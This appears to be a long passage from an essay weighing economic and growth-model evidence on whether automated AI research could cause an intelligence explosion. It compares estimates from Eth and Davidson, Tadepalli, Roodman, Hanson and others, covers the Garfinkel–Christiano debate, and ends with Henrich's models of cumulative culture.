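Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use a similar equation for AI research itself, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They ask what would happen if AI systems did all the work of improving AI software while the amount of computer hardware stayed the same. If the software became twice as efficient, the same computers could run twice as many AI researchers. S would therefore rise in proportion to A, where A now means the efficiency of AI software:

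growth of A = α C^λ A^(λ − β)

C is the amount of computing power, which stays constant. Growth accelerates if λ/β is greater than 1. For the economy as a whole, λ/β is only about 0.3, so the same loop would die out. But AI software has its own ratio, which one can estimate by dividing the past growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort.

Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months. This is a compromise between two rates: the computing power needed to train a model halves about every eight months, and the cost of running one halves about every four. They conclude that efficiency has probably grown faster than the number of researchers, so AI progress would accelerate. The rates in their evidence vary greatly between fields. The efficiency of running image-recognition systems doubled every 15 months, while that of training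 systems to play the video game Dota doubled every 25 days. In a study of algorithms in general, nearly half of the types examined had hardly improved in decades. Eth and Davidson give most weight to language models because they expect automated AI researchers to be built on them.

Such a loop produces more minds, but not necessarily more able ones. Ord calls it a "labour explosion" and regards it as a sort of lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. He notes that nobody has yet modelled an explosion of intelligence itself. If the illustrative term for ability is included, growth would accelerate when λ + θφ is greater than β, so any positive returns to ability would make acceleration easier. Forethought's report says that improvements in what AI can do may have mattered more than improvements in efficiency. Eth and Davidson leave gains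 in what AI can do out of the calculation because they are hard to measure. For example, ChatGPT was more useful in conversation than the GPT-3.5 model it came from, but there is no obvious way to say by what factor.

### Why a crowd may not replace one able mind

In the equation with q, doubling ability has the same effect as multiplying the number of researchers by 2^(θ/λ), which is sixteen if θ is 3 and λ is 3/4. A large enough number of less able minds can therefore replace any mind, however able. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible. On the standard equation, he notes, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Adding q to the equation, as the illustration does, does not solve this problem.

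Tadepalli instead divides AI research into tasks, some of which only humans can do. AI can improve by becoming more efficient at tasks it already does, which is like adding more AI researchers, or by becoming capable of new tasks. Neither can make up for a lack of the other. If AI only becomes more efficient, the remaining human tasks eventually limit the pace of research. If it only becomes capable of more tasks, the same computers have to cover them all with no additional AI labour.

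He therefore has two conditions for acceleration, and AI must meet both:

- The efficiency of AI must grow faster than research effort. He estimates that efficiency has grown by 0.92 a year and effort by 0.86, measured as continuous rates, so the ratio is 1.07.
- The share of tasks that only humans can do must shrink fast enough. He gets a ratio of 3.45 for this condition, where anything above 1 is sufficient.

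The second figure requires a way to measure the share of research that AI can do. Tadepalli uses the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. He then estimates how human working time divides between short and long tasks, and finds that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that only humans could do before. He attributes 46 per cent of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to growth in computing power, which would stop in his scenario.

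All of these inputs are uncertain. When Tadepalli drew them at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times, AI met both conditions in 49 per cent of the draws. He says this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges only represent the spread of existing estimates. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the draws. In the 20 per cent of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, progress never accelerated, and in the 20 per cent with the fastest, it accelerated 85 per cent of the time.

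Tadepalli's model distinguishes between having abler minds and having more of them, but it does not measure the returns to mental ability itself. In the model, an AI either can or cannot do a task, and doing a task better counts as greater efficiency, so quality and quantity are still interchangeable within each task. He finds this easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole. The model also has its own identification problem, because technology has no natural unit. He can estimate the ratios in his two conditions from the data, but not the separate constants that make them up.

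### The missing number

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, include the effect of ability explicitly. They multiply three quantities, and AI progress sustains its own acceleration if the result is greater than 1:

1. The return to research is the percentage by which AI software becomes more efficient for each 1 per cent increase in research effort. In the notation above, this is λ/β.
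2. The effect of ability on research is the percentage by which effective research effort rises when AI becomes 1 per cent more capable, or θ/λ.
3. The effect of software on ability is the percentage by which AI becomes more capable when its software becomes 1 per cent more efficient, or φ.

The product is θφ/β, so this is the same condition as before, with A now standing for AI software. Cunningham and colleagues take the first quantity to be about 1, because software efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. They take the third to be about 6.5, based on how AI models' scores rise with the computing power used to train them. They say they have almost no evidence about the second.

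Cunningham and colleagues measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. They calculate that for acceleration to sustain itself, each additional point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. For comparison, they use a survey in which Anthropic's staff put their productivity gain from AI at about fourfold. Anthropic's models improved by 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, so a fourfold gain comes to 9 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true value further below the threshold. But they also think that each point has been adding more to productivity over time.

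The threshold is no more certain than the survey figure of 9 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that software efficiency has grown tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the survey figure. In a note for METR (2026), two of the team call the calculation "very loose" and describe the effect of ability on algorithmic progress as the most uncertain part of the model.

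Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating the effect of ability by asking how many copies of a weaker AI system one better system is worth. They represent AI research labour as C^γ K, which has the same form as q^θ S^λ, where C is the ability of the systems and K is the computing power used to run them. Older research on the trade-off between training a model for longer and running it for longer implies a γ of between 0.15 and 0.3. The effect of ability on research is then γ multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running AI. Even with γ at 0.3, that share would have to be slightly more than half to reach the threshold. AI companies do not publish this share, and the values of γ combine two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models.

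The table shows how much of this work rests on the human record and how much on assumption.

| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of research effort in the whole economy | about 4% a year | the record since 1930 |
| λ for the whole economy | 3/4 or 1 | assumption |
| β for the whole economy | 2.4 or 3.1 | the record since 1930, given the assumed λ |
| Return to research on AI software | about 0.8 to 4 | growth of software efficiency and research effort, mostly while humans did the work |
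| Effect of software on AI ability | 6.5 | comparisons of AI models trained with different amounts of computing power |
| Effect of ability on research | unknown | a threshold of 0.15, with 0.09 from a staff survey |

Recent AI systems differ in ability, so in principle we could use them to estimate the number that we can't get from human history. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI might become much better at optimising software without improving at most other work. A single measure of ability would then be misleading.

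### How long each round takes

The equations also assume that every improvement starts helping with research immediately. Ord shows that this assumption matters a great deal when growth accelerates. Suppose technology starts at 1 and grows at a yearly rate equal to its square. If the improvement is continuous, technology becomes infinite after one year. If each round of improvement takes a year and only then feeds into the next, technology goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 over four years, but it never becomes infinite.

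Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. He proves that technology can become infinite in a finite time only if the rounds shorten fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into that time. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described such a case in 1985. If AI researchers doubled the speed of computers in two years and then worked twice as fast themselves, the next doubling would take one year and the one after that six months. They would complete infinitely many doublings within four years.

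Ord thinks rounds are very unlikely to become arbitrarily short. An AI system might redesign the software tools around it in seconds, but designing a better way to train models takes months, and developing new chip-making equipment can take decades. He thinks growth could plausibly speed up while AI takes over research from humans, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once rounds can get no shorter, and finally level off. It could level off well below the limits of intelligence, for example because the AI lacked the data to learn certain skills. Meeting the condition θφ > β does not guarantee unlimited acceleration, because θ and φ could both fall as AI improves.

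### Thorstad's argument from harder problems

Thorstad uses falling research productivity to argue that AI is unlikely to improve itself by many orders of magnitude in a short time. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting any fish back. The shallow, easily fooled fish are caught first, and the rest are deeper and warier, so each catch takes longer. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Developed countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Computer chips followed the same pattern, and Thorstad sees no reason why improving AI should be an exception.

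He anticipates the reply that AI systems might be better researchers than people. He accepts that they would cope better with the large amount of knowledge researchers must master, which is one cause of the decline. But he says that fishing out is "a feature of problems, not agents". Any sensible researcher makes the easy discoveries first, and what remains is harder for whoever comes next. Even a small decline in productivity would become very large over many rounds of self-improvement. He concludes that people who predict an intelligence explosion need strong evidence that growth would continue despite this decline, and that they have not provided it.

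In terms of the equation, Thorstad claims that β is greater than zero and that a more able researcher does not change β. If research effort and ability both stay the same, growth will fall towards zero. But he is arguing against the hypothesis that ability will rise. He recognises in a note that greater intelligence would be an additional input to research, whereas his claim is about what a fixed amount of input achieves. Whether progress slows then depends on how fast the inputs grow compared with the difficulty of the problems. His examples show that problems get harder, but not whether the difficulty grows faster than the inputs.

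His point about many rounds of self-improvement applies in both directions. If β is 1 and θφ is 0.8, each doubling of technology reduces its growth rate by about 13 per cent, and after ten doublings the growth rate is a quarter of its starting value. If θφ is instead 1.2, each doubling raises the growth rate by about 15 per cent, and after ten doublings it is four times as high. A small difference accumulates either way, so it matters which side of the threshold AI is on. Eth and Davidson, Tadepalli, and Cunningham and colleagues all include diminishing returns in their models and try to estimate this.

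Thorstad is more persuasive about the earlier arguments for an explosion. Chalmers defended his proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing. He suggested that Turing was only somewhat better than the average person at designing machines, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, so the example is about design skill, not intelligence. It also comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available.

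Bostrom argued that the speed of improvement equals "optimization power", the quality-weighted effort put into design, divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of making progress. This is close to dividing q^θ S^λ by A^β. According to the *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, Bostrom believed that roughly constant effort had doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months. If that were true, more able designers would speed up progress without having to overcome any increase in difficulty. But the chip industry needed about 18 times as much effort to maintain its pace, so Bostrom had left out the rising difficulty that β represents.

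Thorstad's objection to the Turing example, that one moment in history cannot show what will happen over a long period, also applies to the newer estimates. Tadepalli's conditions describe what happens as technology advances without limit, but his data cover only a few years. Cunningham and colleagues explain how AI progress could meet the condition for acceleration now and fail to meet it later. If AI can improve only some of the software involved in training a model, the rest will eventually limit progress. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power, and AI reduces what one of them needs to almost nothing while the other stays the same. The system becomes nearly twice as efficient, and further improvements to the first process cannot take it past twice. An estimate from the period when efficiency was doubling would indicate acceleration, even though AI could add little more.

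## Which stretch of the past to extrapolate

Estimates from a few years of AI research may not hold for long, so many forecasters start from the much longer record of economic growth. But growth has not kept to one pace. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the earliest doublings probably took thousands of years. Forecasters who look only at the last century or two will expect roughly the present pace to continue, but those who go back to the Stone Age will see that growth has sped up enormously and may expect it to do so again.

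In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) sets out the case for expecting the present pace to continue. American output per person has grown by about 1.7 per cent a year since 1820. The United Nations expects population growth to slow, and countries that have grown quickly by catching up with richer ones will have less room to do so. World growth should therefore settle at 2.5 per cent a year or less. At 2.5 per cent, output would double every 28 years and reach about seven times its 2019 level by 2100. Growth would be slower still if productivity rises by constant amounts rather than constant percentages, as Philippon finds and as Callum Jones and colleagues also find.

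### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson goes back two million years and fits eras of steady growth, which he calls "growth modes", to 54 estimates of world output. In the formula he prefers, output doubled every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting, every 909 years under farming, and doubles every 6.3 years once industry has fully taken over. The world economy has never doubled that fast. Hanson says this is because industry replaces the older mode gradually, and the change was only about half complete in 2000.

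To forecast the next mode, he assumes it will speed up growth by about as much as earlier ones did. Farming grew about 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 144 times as fast as farming. Dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, by 246 gives a new doubling time of 1.3 weeks, and dividing it by 144 gives 2.3 weeks. Even at the slower rate, output would grow more than six-million-fold in a year.

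The date is less certain. If each mode lasts until output has grown by as much as it did in the previous mode, the next one should have started in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of measuring how long modes last give dates between 2067 and 2120. Hanson concludes that a new mode could well arrive within a century. He admits the numbers sound fantastic, but points out that an accurate forecast of farming or industry would have sounded just as strange beforehand.

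His forecast also depends on how he combines the modes. A simpler formula, which adds four exponential curves, fits the same data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent instead of 1.7. It gives a new doubling time between 18 days and four years.

Neither formula includes mental ability. Hanson tentatively links industry to a new way of spreading knowledge, through networks of specialists who publish their results. If that is right, output began to grow over a hundred times faster without any change in people's brains, so the size of the jump doesn't show what better brains would add.

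### Curves that reach infinity

Other forecasters see one continuous acceleration instead of separate eras. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, argues that for most of history the growth rate of the population was proportional to its size. Any number of people can use an idea once someone has had it, so a larger population produces more ideas for everyone, and better technology feeds a larger population. When the population doubles, its growth rate doubles, so the next doubling takes half as long. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, as in Solomonoff's example of AI researchers who speed up their own computers.

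Kremer tested the link between population and technology by comparing regions that rising seas separated at the end of the last ice age. The largest should have had the most people and so the most ideas. Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* and the blog post *More people, more ideas* quote his ranking for about 1500, when Europeans restored contact. The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by size. The population of Flinders Island, which is near Tasmania and has only 680 square kilometres of land, died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated it.

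If size made no difference, five regions would fall into this order by chance only once in 120 times. But five is a small number of cases, and the regions differed in more than size. A larger region is also likely to have more kinds of plants and animals that people can domesticate. Even without these problems, the ranking would give no estimate of the returns to intelligence, because Kremer's explanation depends on the number of people in a region and doesn't require them to have had more mental ability than people elsewhere.

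Roodman, who wrote his paper for the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, fitted a more general version of the accelerating curve to world output:

growth rate = s × (output)^B

Here s is a constant that sets the overall pace. If B is 0, growth is steady, and if B is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever output does, as in Kremer's theory. Roodman estimates that B is about 0.55 for the period since 10,000 BC, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 per cent. Growth accelerates more gently than in Kremer's theory, but output still becomes infinite at a finite date.

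*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman's plainer account of the work, puts that date at 2047, give or take 16 years. He had included random shocks, such as plagues and wars, partly hoping to make infinity possible instead of certain, but the probability of avoiding it was still only 1 in 10^69.

He interprets the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could either surge or collapse, and he considers AI the most plausible cause of a surge. He does not believe output will become infinite, because new inventions take time to spread and energy and natural resources are limited. In his model, growth can accelerate even while research productivity falls, because a richer world can pay for more people, machines and education as well as more research.

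The table compares the forecasts. The fourth row is a curve that Hanson fitted for comparison with his growth modes. Its average error was 10 per cent, and he rejected it.

| Method | Data | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | the last two centuries | output doubles every 28 years or more slowly |
| Growth modes, preferred formula | output since 2 million BC | output doubles every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, probably starting within a century |
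| Growth modes, simple sum | output since 2 million BC | output doubles every 18 days to 4 years |
| Accelerating curve | output since 2 million BC | infinite output in 2004 |
| Accelerating curve with random shocks | output since 10,000 BC | infinite output around 2047 |
| Accelerating curve with random shocks | output since 1 million BC | infinite output around 2041 or 2060, depending on how many recent figures it includes |
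| Accelerating curve with random shocks | population since 10,000 BC | infinite population around 2175 |

The forecasts diverge within a few decades. On Roodman's curve, world output reaches 500 trillion dollars, at 1990 prices, in 2037, whereas with steady growth of 2.5 per cent a year it would reach that level in about 2097.

### Garfinkel's criticism and the replies

These long records contain a lot of guesswork. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, examined them in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) and found very little support for a long-standing acceleration. As far as he can tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in a much older book. When Garfinkel fitted the accelerating formula only to population figures up to 1700, the exponent B came out between −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes steady growth.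 He accepts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but thinks this could have been a single transition.

Estimates of output are even less reliable, because they also require a guess at how much each person produced. Roodman compares two versions for the first thousand years AD. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimates that output per person fell from 467 to 453 dollars a year. Brad De Long's method, which infers income from population growth, gives a rise from 404 to 494.

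Hanson's oldest figures have problems too. He starts with about 10,000 people two million years ago, but Roodman objects that the genetic evidence behind such figures concerns only the breeding population from which people today descend, so others may have been alive. If there were really 100,000 people, population would have doubled about every 374,000 years to reach four million by 10,000 BC, and Hanson's method would give a next doubling time of less than a week. Hanson also uses an estimate of half a million people for around 750,000 BC. Roodman checked the multiplication behind it, 34.5 million square kilometres at 0.28 people per square kilometre, and got 9.65 million. When Roodman wrote to the scientist who had published the estimate, the scientist readily supposed that it was a mistake.

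Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Garfinkel. He accepts that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too poor to show whether growth was speeding up, but thinks that discarding them weakens both sides' arguments. A model that splits history into three separate eras has more adjustable numbers than a single curve, so it can fit almost any data, and Christiano considers each particular version of it less likely before seeing the data. He also thinks that growth must have sped up somewhat before industry. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it 13,000-fold, far more than anyone believes. But his own figures show that this argument depends heavily on the population estimates. If population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives about a hundredfold increase, which is much more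 plausible.

Garfinkel answered that foragers, farmers and industrial societies grew in different ways. Farmers cleared land and bred better crops, while industrial societies had fossil fuels and organised research. He doubts that one formula with a few fixed numbers can describe them all. He does not consider the figures after 1500 decisive either, because part of the population growth came from a single event, the arrival of maize and potatoes from the Americas.

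In his reply to *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, Roodman objected instead that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B is 1, even though any value above 0 eventually leads to infinite output. Roodman is open to the idea that growth speeds up in distinct episodes, but he says this need not make the future any calmer. If the next episode doubled output in weeks, another might follow within days and double it in seconds. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration.

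The two sides ended up closer to each other than the forecasts are. Garfinkel considers a single transition and a noisy long-run acceleration about equally plausible. Christiano says history alone leads him only to "maybe, maybe not" on whether growth will soon take off. That is a much weaker claim than a date of 2047, but it still contradicts anyone who is sure the next century will resemble the last.

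### The outside view and the Lucas critique

Roodman and Hanson both defend their use of such patterns as an outside view, a forecast based on similar past cases. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people forecast more accurately when they add this kind of evidence to what they know about the specific case. Someone planning a new kitchen may have a convincing schedule, but how long other people's kitchens took is usually a better guide.

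Hanson's further reason, directed at Yudkowsky, is that new abstractions are easy to invent, and one that applies only to an unprecedented event has never been tested. He therefore prefers to reason about the distant future with concepts that have already worked on familiar cases. "Returns on cognitive reinvestment", Yudkowsky's name for what a mind gains by improving minds, is open to this objection, because no mind has yet redesigned itself in the way he describes. But a growth mode is an abstraction too, and Hanson has only three modes of economic growth to test it on. Roodman adds that nobody has a simple theory of why growth should come in episodes.

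A forecaster told to use similar cases still has to decide which cases are similar. Roodman counts both growth modes and accelerating curves as outside views, and says one could even include the growth of bacteria. Comparing AI with farming and industry gives two cases, and in Hanson's model growth sped up more than a hundredfold in both. Comparing it with railways, electric power and computers gives more cases, but American output per person grew at much the same rate through all of them. Someone else might compare AI with the evolution of the human brain. Each of these reference classes has something in common with AI, and choosing between them requires an opinion about what AI will change, which is the kind of judgement the outside view was supposed to replace.

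Yudkowsky relies instead on the Lucas critique, the argument that a pattern may fail once its causes change, so he thinks forecasters should study the causes directly. The nuclear reactor he uses to explain self-improvement also shows why. In his account, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago pulled a control rod out of the reactor in steps. Before the chain reaction became self-sustaining, the neutron level rose after each step and then levelled off. Anyone who had seen only the graph would have expected it to level off again. Fermi understood what the neutrons were doing, and correctly predicted that the level would keep climbing once the rod was pulled out another twelve inches.

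Fermi could make that prediction because he had a tested theory of fission. Yudkowsky admits that nobody understands minds well enough to predict the equivalent moment for AI. He proposes that each side state its assumptions about the returns to improving minds precisely enough for historical evidence to rule some of them out. This would partly answer Hanson's objection, but the equations in the previous section show that many assumptions could still fit the evidence.

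### Engineers who run on their own chips

In an exchange with Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who forecasts from long exponential trends in computing, Yudkowsky applies the Lucas critique to a single curve. He supposes that computer chips have been doubling in speed every 18 months, and asks whether they would keep to that schedule if the engineers' minds started to run on the chips they design.

A naive calculation follows the same steps as Solomonoff's. The first doubling takes 18 months, the next takes 9 because the engineers now think twice as fast, and the one after that takes 4.5. The chips would double infinitely many times within 36 months.

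People who expect the old schedule to continue can dispute this. Engineers have used computers to design chips for decades without shortening the doubling time, perhaps because each doubling has been harder than the last. If each doubling required twice as much thinking as the one before, engineers who thought twice as fast after each doubling would still take 18 months to reach the next.

The measured increase in difficulty is much smaller than that. Bloom and colleagues found an 18-fold rise in researchers, which comes to about 16 per cent per doubling when spread over twenty doublings. With this increase included, the doubling times still shrink, from 18 months to 10.4 and then 6, and the limit moves only from 36 months to about 43. This calculation assumes that one engineer thinking twice as fast is worth two engineers, which nobody has shown.

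Yudkowsky need not believe the calculation either, because his argument requires only that the doubling time could change when the engineers do. Some of the work consists of building factories and testing materials, which would not go faster just because the engineers thought faster. If that took 6 of the original 18 months, the doubling times would be 18, 12, 9, 7.5 months and so on, never falling below 6. Chips would improve up to three times as fast as before, but they would never become infinitely fast. Doubling took 18 months when the engineers' brains stayed the same while the chips improved, so a forecaster who still expects 18 months after the engineers change has to explain why.

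Using the curve to predict a different quantity is riskier still. Kurzweil expected progress in computing to raise economic growth sharply, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* found no obvious increase. Growth exceeded 3.5 per cent only in 2004 and 2021, which the review attributes to a housing boom and the recovery from the pandemic.

### How to judge a choice of period

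A long record is more useful if the cause of past growth still operates. In Kremer's theory, better technology leads to more people, who have more ideas. That loop broke in the twentieth century, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. In 1960, the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extended the population curve from before this change and projected an infinite population by 2026. World population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

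AI could restore the feedback loop, because a richer world could buy more computers and run more AI researchers on them without waiting for children to grow up. This is a good reason to take the older record seriously, and a better one than how well the curve fits. But it concerns only the number of minds. A system that was also more able than any person would add something the loop has never had.

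Forecasters can also check a method by asking what it would have predicted at an earlier date. Assuming steady growth gives poor forecasts across a transition. If output had kept doubling every 909 years after 1820, it would have grown by 16 per cent by 2019, but it grew about a hundredfold.

Hanson's method predicts the speed of a new growth mode better than its timing. Applied to hunting and farming alone, using his later estimates of their growth rates, it gives a doubling time of about four to six years for the next mode. That is close to the 6.3 years he assigns to industry, though well below the 19 years that the latest doubling took. It puts the start of the new mode at around AD 3200, some 1,200 years too late. Using data up to 1900, Hanson also tested how well his formulas predicted growth in output over the twentieth century. The simple sum of curves predicted 35-fold growth and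 his preferred formula predicted 22-fold, while the actual figure was 37-fold. Industry was well under way by 1900, so this tests only how well he can extend an existing mode. For the years 2000 to 2019, after he wrote, his preferred formula implies that output would grow about 2.7-fold, but it only doubled.

Roodman ran similar tests on his accelerating curve. When he fitted it to data up to 1700 and simulated many possible futures, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of them. As he added later data, output in 1870 and 1913 was again above the 90th percentile of the simulations, while every figure since 1990 has been low in their range. The curve that ends in 2047 implied growth of more than 6 per cent a year by 2019, but actual growth had averaged less than 4 per cent since 2000. The curve therefore failed to predict both how fast output grew during the Industrial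 Revolution and how steady growth has been recently.

The remaining check is to make a different but equally reasonable choice and see how far the answer moves. Roodman's date hardly changes if he raises or lowers all the ancient figures within their margins of error, which gives 2043 or 2050. It changes much more if he replaces output with population, which moves the date to 2175. If he uses output per person, the fitted curve typically reaches infinity before 6600 BC, so it cannot describe the history that followed.

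Hanson's forecasts also shift when he changes his method. In a separate model, he represented the cause explicitly by having machines take over human work. According to a reader's comment on Overcoming Bias, world output in that model doubles every 18 months. That is much faster than today's growth, but more than thirty times slower than the 2.3-week doubling he got from the pattern of past growth modes.

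Dates and doubling times therefore depend too heavily on the forecaster's choices for anyone to plan around them. The evidence that growth can change speed is much firmer. Even Garfinkel, who trusts the ancient figures least, agrees that growth sped up sharply around the Industrial Revolution. People's brains had not changed from their grandparents' generation to theirs.

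## How knowledge builds up across many minds

If technological progress sped up while human brains stayed the same, something else must have changed. One possibility is how many people could learn from one another and how well they did it.

The Ona and Yahgan people of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, hunted with bone-tipped arrows. Making one took 14 steps, seven tools, four kinds of wood and six other materials, according to the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). Small errors in straightening the wood or attaching the feathers greatly affected how well the arrow worked. It is hard to believe that any one hunter invented the whole procedure, and arrows like these are a product of cumulative culture.

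### From one arrow-maker to the next

A beginner learns by watching an experienced arrow-maker and trying to do the same. The beginner can see the movements and the finished arrow but has to guess at the knowledge behind them. Most copies are therefore worse than the original. A few are better, because the beginner made a lucky mistake or tried something new.

Henrich notes from field studies and laboratory experiments that people tend to imitate whoever is most skilled, successful or prestigious. Beginners therefore copy an unusually good arrow instead of an average one, which preserves lucky improvements that would soon disappear if beginners chose their teachers at random. Over many generations, these accidents can improve the craft. *Eureka!*, an article on how innovation develops, uses the term "cultural ratcheting" for this process because each generation can start where the last one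 stopped.

A group can lose knowledge it has built up. If only two people know how to attach feathers to an arrow and both die before teaching anyone, the group loses the technique, however useful it was. A larger group is less likely to lose a skill this way because more people know it.

People also invent by combining things they already have, such as a bone point and a wooden shaft. The number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of ideas, from 45 pairs with ten ideas to 4,950 with 100. But somebody has to know both ideas to combine them, so invention depends partly on contact between people who know different things. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* describes a computer model in which a migrant brings unfamiliar ideas to a new population and sets off a burst of invention. If migrants are very rare, the population gradually loses what it gained, because it is still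 too small to keep so many inventions in use.

### The collective brain

Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, argue that inventions come from whole societies rather than from a talented few. They compare a society to a brain and its members to the parts of it. On this view, three things strongly influence Muthukrishna and Henrich's rate of innovation:

- sociality, or how many people there are to learn from and how well connected they are
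- transmission fidelity, or how accurately people learn from each other
- cultural variance, or how much their ideas and methods differ.

Muthukrishna says more bluntly in *Our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016), an LSE press release about the work, that for an innovator, "it's better to be social rather than smart". He accepts that people differ in raw skill, but thinks exposure to new and different ideas is what predicts the difference between Steve Jobs and an ordinary person.

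A larger population is more likely to produce an invention partly because more people could think of it, but greater ability can raise the odds just as much. Suppose that one person in 10,000 will think of a particular invention in their lifetime. In a generation of 1,000 people, the chance that somebody thinks of it is about 10 per cent. With 10,000 people, it is 63 per cent. The chance is also 63 per cent with 1,000 people if each is ten times as likely to have the idea. A larger population has a further advantage only after the invention exists, because more people can then learn it, improve it and keep it from being lost.

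The collective-brain view also gives understanding a smaller role than most people expect. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* (Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues, 2021) traces innovations to lucky mistakes, small improvements and new combinations. People usually understand the things around them less well than they think, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues doubt that large advances often come from reasoning about causes.

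In 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues ran an experiment with a wheel that rolled down a sloping track. The wheel had four spokes with a movable weight on each, and participants tried to place the weights so that it would roll faster. They worked in chains of five. Each person had five attempts and saw the previous person's last two arrangements and their results. The wheels got faster along the chain, but the participants did not get better at predicting which of two wheels would be faster. In other chains, people also passed on written theories about how the wheel worked. This did not speed up progress, because most theories covered only part of the physics and led the next person to explore fewer arrangements.

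François Osiurak and colleagues repeated part of the experiment in 2021 and got a different result. In their chains, understanding improved along with the wheels. They concluded that both social learning and technical reasoning, the ability to work out how physical things behave, are important for cumulative culture.

The wheel in Derex and colleagues' experiment is easy to improve by trial and error, because it has only four adjustable weights and each attempt gives a clear result within seconds. If each weight could go in ten positions, there would be 10,000 arrangements. A machine with twenty such parts would have 10^20, and no chain of people could get far by trying them without some idea of which ones to skip. If Derex and colleagues are right, people can improve some technology without understanding it, but the experiment cannot show how much faster they would improve it if they understood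 more.

### How many people it takes to keep a skill

Henrich's 2004 paper contains a mathematical model of the ratchet. Everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the last one. The average skill of the population then changes by this amount:

change in average skill = −a + b(0.577 + ln N)

N is the number of people who learn from one another, and ln N is its natural logarithm. The typical copy falls short of the original by a, so a is large for skills that are hard to learn. b measures how much the copies vary. The 0.577 comes from the lopsided curve Henrich uses to describe this variation, in which a few copies are much better than the rest.

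In every generation, people gain by copying the best person, who in a population of N people is better than the average by b ln N. But the average copy is worse than the original by a − 0.577b. The population keeps the skill only if the gain is at least as large as the loss, which requires N to be at least e^(a/b − 0.577). The smallest population that can keep the skill is about 1,670 people if a is eight times b, and about 616 if a is seven times b. A population of 1,000 would therefore keep improving the easier skill, where a is seven times b, while slowly losing the harder one.

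In this model, population size affects the gain in each generation only through its logarithm, so a tenfold increase adds 2.3b whether the population grows from 100 to 1,000 or from 1 million to 10 million. Better learning has a much larger effect because it reduces a directly. The table shows the smallest population that can keep a skill, and how far that number falls if every learner loses half as much in copying while b stays the same.

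| How hard the skill is to copy (a/b) | People needed | People needed if a is halved |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 616 | 19 |
| 8 | 1,670 | 31 |
| 12 | 91,400 | 227 |
| 16 | 5 million | 1,670 |

For the hardest skill in the table, halving the copying loss has the same effect as multiplying the population by about 3,000. Ability and numbers can therefore substitute for each other, and people who use the model to argue that numbers matter more are leaving out half of it. Henrich could leave out ability because he was comparing human populations, which he assumed have the same mental abilities. He had no measurements of a or b for real skills and hoped archaeologists would get some by experiment. We also don't know how much more able a learner would have to be to halve the copying loss.

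Better copying does not always help, since b matters too. Learners who made smaller errors of every kind might reduce a and b by the same proportion. The ratio a/b would not change, so they would need just as many people to keep the skill. With perfect copying, a and b would both be zero, and the population would never lose the skill or improve it.

### Tasmania

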